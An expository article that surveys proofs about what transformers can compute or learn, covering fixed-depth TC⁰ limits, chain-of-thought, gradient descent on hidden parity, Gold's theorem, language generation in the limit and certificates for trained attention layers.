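Proofs also differ in what they rule out. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a given class of functions contains the right answer, whether a program can compute it, and whether a learner can find it from data. Some proofs show that no setting of a transformer's weights computes the answer. Others apply even when suitable weights exist, and show that gradient descent would take too long to find them. A theorem from 1967 applies to every learner, because the examples never settle which answer is right.

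### What no weights can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length and each gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can average n numbers, the main operation in attention, at a fixed depth, so they can also compute a fixed stack of layers. The theorem applies when the numbers inside the transformer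 have a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to precision far beyond practical levels.

Such a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, whatever its weights. But showing that a problem is outside TC⁰ usually takes an unproven assumption:

- If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then the transformer can't solve every system of linear equations. Nor can it always tell whether a given grammar generates a given sentence.
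- If TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, then it can't always tell whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.
- The permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs, needs no such assumption. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits can't compute it, under a strict rule about how the circuits for different input lengths must resemble each other. Chiang's version of the limit satisfies that rule.

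As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, these results concern exact answers on long enough inputs, from a model that does not read its own output. The necessary length can be enormous. One example is finding the final order of five cups after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. Theorists widely conjecture that this problem is outside TC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). But a transformer could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs and repeat, halving the list each time. If each round took three layers, 60 layers could handle 2²⁰ instructions, or about a million. This method would still fail on a long enough list, but few users would ever reach the limit.

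### How written steps lift the limit

When a model writes intermediate steps, it reads them back as input, so each new token adds another pass through the layers. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order after every instruction. It then only has to apply one instruction at a time, however long the list is.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much different numbers of steps add. The table combines its results with a tighter limit for short chains included in the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

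| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What suitable weights can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Also any problem that takes one reading and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two towns on a map of one-way roads |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

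Short chains add so little because a circuit can try them all. If the model writes ten steps and each is a 0 or a 1, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check them side by side, looking for the one that the model would really write. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves the general case. With an alphabet of A symbols, the number of chains of length c log₂ n is

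A^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ A),

which is a polynomial in n. This method fails for chains as long as the input, since 1,000 binary steps allow 2^1,000 chains.

The proof for polynomial chains has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token records one move and the symbol the machine wrote. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then finds the symbol the machine wrote the last time it was there.

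These proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The chains can also be very long. With n² steps, a 1,000-token input needs a chain of a million tokens.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

Parity is a standard example of a task that a network could do but has trouble learning by gradient descent. The input is a string of n random bits, and the model must predict whether a hidden subset of k of those bits has an odd sum. It learns from strings labeled with the right answers.

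Counting the ones in a fixed subset is a TC⁰ problem, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that wide enough transformers can solve every TC⁰ problem, so the architecture is not the obstacle. The examples also contain enough information to identify the subset. With 100 bits and a subset of 10, there are about 17 trillion candidate subsets, and each example eliminates about half of those that remain, so 60 examples almost always leave only the right one. A program can find the subset from about 110 examples in roughly a million operations by treating them as simultaneous equations.

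To see what the gradient reveals, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The right answer y is then the product of the hidden bits, which is −1 when their sum is odd. Let f(x) be the network's output for the string x, and let g(x) be the rate at which that output changes with one of the weights. If the loss is the average of ½(f − y)², its slope for that weight is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of y(x)g(x).

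Only the second average depends on the hidden subset, so everything the gradient can reveal about the subset is in that term.

Now compare the answers for two different subsets. If we multiply them together, the bits that the subsets share cancel out, and the product of the remaining bits averages zero. The answers for all the candidate subsets are therefore uncorrelated with each other, and a single function g can't correlate strongly with many of them. In symbols,

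Σ (average of y_S(x)g(x))² ≤ average of g(x)²,

where the sum runs over every candidate subset S. The number of candidates is C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), so the typical size of the useful term is at most 1/√C(n, k) of the typical size of g. The next table gives this limit for 100 bits.

| Size of hidden subset | Candidate subsets | Largest typical signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0025 |
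| 5 | 75 million | 0.00012 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 0.00000024 |

In a batch of B examples, random variation changes the measured average by about 1/√B. Reducing this noise to the level of the signal takes a batch with about as many examples as there are candidates. Smaller batches don't help much, because they are noisier and training needs correspondingly more of them. The computation required therefore grows roughly as n^k/k! when k is small compared with n, so training is feasible for a subset of three but not for a subset of ten.

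The argument assumes that training uses noisy averages over examples, as it does in practice. A specially constructed network trained with exact arithmetic on one example at a time could learn what the argument rules out.

Written steps remove the difficulty if the training data include them. Suppose each example also lists the running result after the first hidden bit, the second and so on. Each result is the previous one multiplied by one of the 100 bits. Multiplying by the right bit predicts the new result perfectly, while multiplying by any other bit gives a value uncorrelated with it. A batch of 1,000 examples is plenty to tell them apart, since the noise in the measured correlations is about 0.03. The model has to choose among 100 bits ten times, which makes 1,000 possibilities instead of 17 trillion. Because training supplies the correct earlier results, the model can learn all ten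 choices from the same examples.

Letting the model write steps is not enough if training checks only the final answer, because the signal is then as weak as before. The path-finding task was hard for a similar reason, since training gave no reward for learning only part of the method.

### What examples alone cannot settle

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only valid sentences of an unknown language. The sentences can come in any order, as long as every one appears eventually. The learner guesses the language after each sentence and succeeds if it settles permanently on the right one.

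Gold proved that some simple families of languages are impossible to learn in this sense. Suppose language 1 contains only "a", language 2 contains "a" and "aa", and so on, while one further language contains every string of a's. If a learner can identify every finite language in this family, an opponent can repeat "a" until the learner guesses language 1, then add "aa" until it guesses language 2, and so on. Continued forever, this lists every string of a's, so the right answer is the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

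The same argument covers the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have often taken such results as formal support for innate grammar, the idea behind the experiments on impossible languages. But Gold's learner must identify the language exactly, without ever being told that a sentence is wrong, while an opponent controls the order in which sentences appear. A learner can always succeed if it is given a finite list of languages that includes the right one.

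In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the goal so that a learner only has to reach a point after which it always produces new valid sentences. They proved that this is possible for any family of infinite languages that can be arranged in a numbered list. For example, let each "language" be the multiples of some hidden number. After seeing 12, a learner can't tell whether the hidden number is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, but it can safely produce 24, 36 and every later multiple of 12. However, if the hidden number is 4, this learner won't produce 8 until it has seen more examples.

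Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result doesn't limit how many examples the learner needs. Arenas and colleagues, in work they first posted in November 2025, showed that the number can be impossibly large. Suppose the language is one of two infinite ones that have exactly a million sentences in common, and the learner has seen just those million. Any new sentence is missing from at least one of the languages, so no guess is safe. The size of the overlap therefore determines how many examples the learner might need:

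- For two regular languages, the overlap can be finite but huge. Machines with a number of internal states proportional to 10 are enough to create a pair for which 2^100 examples, or about 10^30, do not guarantee success. The requirement grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages in the family.
- For context-free languages, which allow nested phrases, no algorithm can take any two grammars for infinite languages and state a sufficient number of examples. Arenas and colleagues construct grammars whose overlap has 2^t sentences if a given program stops after t steps. An algorithm that always gave a sufficient number could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

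This is a worst case, because the proof allows an opponent to withhold for as long as possible any sentence that belongs to only one of the languages. An ordinary sample of text would probably include such a sentence soon. The learner must also never make a mistake after reaching the stated number.

Letting a learner miss some short strings can greatly reduce the memory it needs. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) considers regular languages recognized by finite automata with at most s states. Identifying such a language exactly takes memory exponential in s. With only polynomial memory, a learner can still reach a description that contains no invalid strings and omits no valid string longer than 2s − 2 symbols (98 symbols for 50 states).

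### A proof about the word "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, argue that language models can't learn what "every" means. In their task, a model reads a list such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is not blue" and judges whether it is consistent with "every object is blue". The proof rests on these premises:

1. To know the meaning of "every", a model must judge correctly even when there are infinitely many objects.
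2. A model has learned this if, assuming that every object is blue, it gives a list a probability above some fixed threshold exactly when the list is consistent with that assumption.
3. The probability a model gives to a list falls below any threshold as the list gets longer.
4. Alternatively, the model starts by treating all possible rules as equally likely, and shorter lists reveal nothing about longer ones.

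The conclusion needs the first two premises and either of the others.

To judge whether every object in a list is blue, a reader can answer yes until it meets one that isn't, and no from then on. This rule needs one bit of memory and works for lists of any finite length, though no reader, human or machine, can finish an infinite one. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that covers all rules of this simple logical kind, so weights that implement this one exist, at least in an idealised transformer.

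The threshold uses the probability of a list to measure confidence in a judgment about it, but these are different quantities. A list of 1,000 statements might have a probability of 2^−1,000, yet a model that has read the list could be 99.9% sure that everything on it is blue. By this definition, even someone who understood "every" perfectly would fail if they were unsure which object the list would mention next.

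Asher and colleagues derive the falling probabilities from the rule that a list's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities. This rule shows that the probability can't rise as the list grows, but not that it falls below every threshold. For instance, the product ¾ × 15/16 × 63/64 × … never falls below 0.68. Real models leave some probability for other tokens at each step, so the premise that the probability falls below every threshold is probably true of them. But the premise matters only if the threshold is a good test of learning.

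The alternative premise assumes that generalising to longer lists is impossible. If short lists contain no information about longer ones, no learner could work out the rule from them. But neural networks favour some rules over others from the start. Wei's multiplication network, for example, learned from short numbers and then handled far longer ones.

The experiments don't support the proof much either. BERT answered correctly when both of two objects were blue but failed all five examples in which one was not blue. A related model, RoBERTa, got all nine consistent lists right but only 4 of 53 inconsistent ones. Both models seem to have been biased towards answering "yes". A limit that appears only on long lists can't explain mistakes with two objects. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better but gave unstable answers, and all these models are now old.

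Asher and colleagues are right that ordinary training gives no guarantee of correct answers at every length. A better reason to expect errors on long lists is that standard attention spreads its weight over more items as the list grows. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) cites a network with standard attention that correctly identified the highest-priority item in only 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items.

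### Ways around the proofs

Whether a proof matters in practice often depends on whether users can relax one of its conditions. The table shows the effects of four common changes.

| Change | Fixed-depth limit | Hidden parity | Gold's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept approximate answers | Often helps | Doesn't help: a wrong subset is right half the time | Can help a great deal |
| Limit the length of inputs | Helps | Helps if few bits matter | Removes the problem in principle |
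| Write intermediate steps | Helps | Helps if training supplies the steps | Adds no information |
| Use tools | Helps | Helps: a short program can find the subset | Helps only if the tool brings new information |

Approximation doesn't always avoid the fixed-depth limit, because theorists have proved that for some problems even a roughly correct answer is hard to compute. Gold's theorem no longer applies if inputs have limited length, because only finitely many languages are then possible, although there may be far too many to search.

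Chatbots usually write intermediate steps and can often run programs, so a proof about a transformer that answers immediately is weak evidence of what a chatbot can do. The proof may still be relevant to what the model can work out without writing anything down.

### When the assumptions fail

Many hardness proofs assume that some problem has no fast algorithm, and several of these assumptions proved false in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two of them using an idea from an Anthropic model. One was the 3SUM hypothesis. Theorists had believed that the time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers must grow essentially as n², but the new algorithm takes time proportional to n^1.9992. The other hypothesis concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points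 on a map, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

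A result that depended on one of these hypotheses may still be true, but its proof no longer supports it. The practical effect can be tiny. For a billion numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent reduces the work by less than 2%, even ignoring overheads. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

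None of the proofs about transformers, parity or Gold's learner described here depends on these hypotheses. The fixed-depth limits depend on TC⁰ being smaller than other classes. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC⁰ equals P. No one had proved that TC⁰ was smaller than even the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, so the conjecture about the cups is also unproven. The result about logical formulas depends on TC⁰ differing from NP, which would follow if P differs from NP. Aaronson noted in October that P ≠ NP was not among OpenAI's new results.

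The October refutations are a reason for some caution about conjectures whose only support is that no one has refuted them for a long time. But TC⁰ = P would be much more surprising than a slightly smaller exponent, because it would mean that every efficient computation could be done in a fixed number of parallel steps.

### Proofs about particular trained weights

Researchers can sometimes prove what one finished network will do. Mohsenvand's network is a small attention layer that stores information about pairs of items and runs repeatedly. It passes on yes-or-no bits instead of real numbers, which can drift.

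One of his theorems shows that with suitable weights this layer can tell whether two colours are enough to colour a map, but that no weights let it tell whether a system of equations about odd and even sums has a solution. (This second problem is different from finding a hidden subset.) The experimental results matched the theorem. After training on maps with at most 32 regions, the layer was right on every test map with 500 regions. On the equations, it gave the same answers whether or not a solution existed.

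The certificates for individual networks concern family relationships. A language model with frozen weights reads statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and a trained layer answers whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer was trained on contexts of at most 16 statements, with feedback only on its final answers. Because it works with a few bits per pair, its behaviour can be written as a finite table, and two checks on that table cover contexts of every size.

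The check for false positives uses a miniature family with only two kinds of people, the descendants of the first person in the question and everyone else. Every context in which the right answer is "no" maps onto this miniature, and any bit that turns on in the full context also turns on in the miniature. So if the layer outputs "no" for the miniature, it outputs "no" for every such context.

The other check is for missed ancestors. It splits a chain of parents and children in the middle and tests whether the bits that mark the two halves always produce the bits that mark the whole. If they do, the layer can join chains of any length, and doubling the length requires only one more repetition.

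The checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct at every size, and Lean verified the proof for nine of them. The checks rejected the five layers that had not learned it. Three of those gave false positives and one never recognised a chain. The fifth was right on all 3,000 random contexts when it could run as long as it needed, but within the allowed number of repetitions it failed on chains of four or more statements. An ordinary test without that limit would not have revealed the problem.

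Mohsenvand widened the second check three times after seeing which layers it had failed to certify. The perfect record is therefore partly a result of adjusting the method to these networks, though the adjustments don't weaken the proofs.

All five rejected layers came from a set of ten runs in which the layer also had to learn, from the answers alone, which person in each sentence was the parent. The other five runs differed only in their random start, and they succeeded. So the rejections apply to particular weights and don't show that the layer or its training was incapable of the task.

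The certificates assume that no one is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model has read the statements correctly. The last assumption still has to be checked by ordinary testing. The largest language model tested, with 7 billion parameters, read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly.
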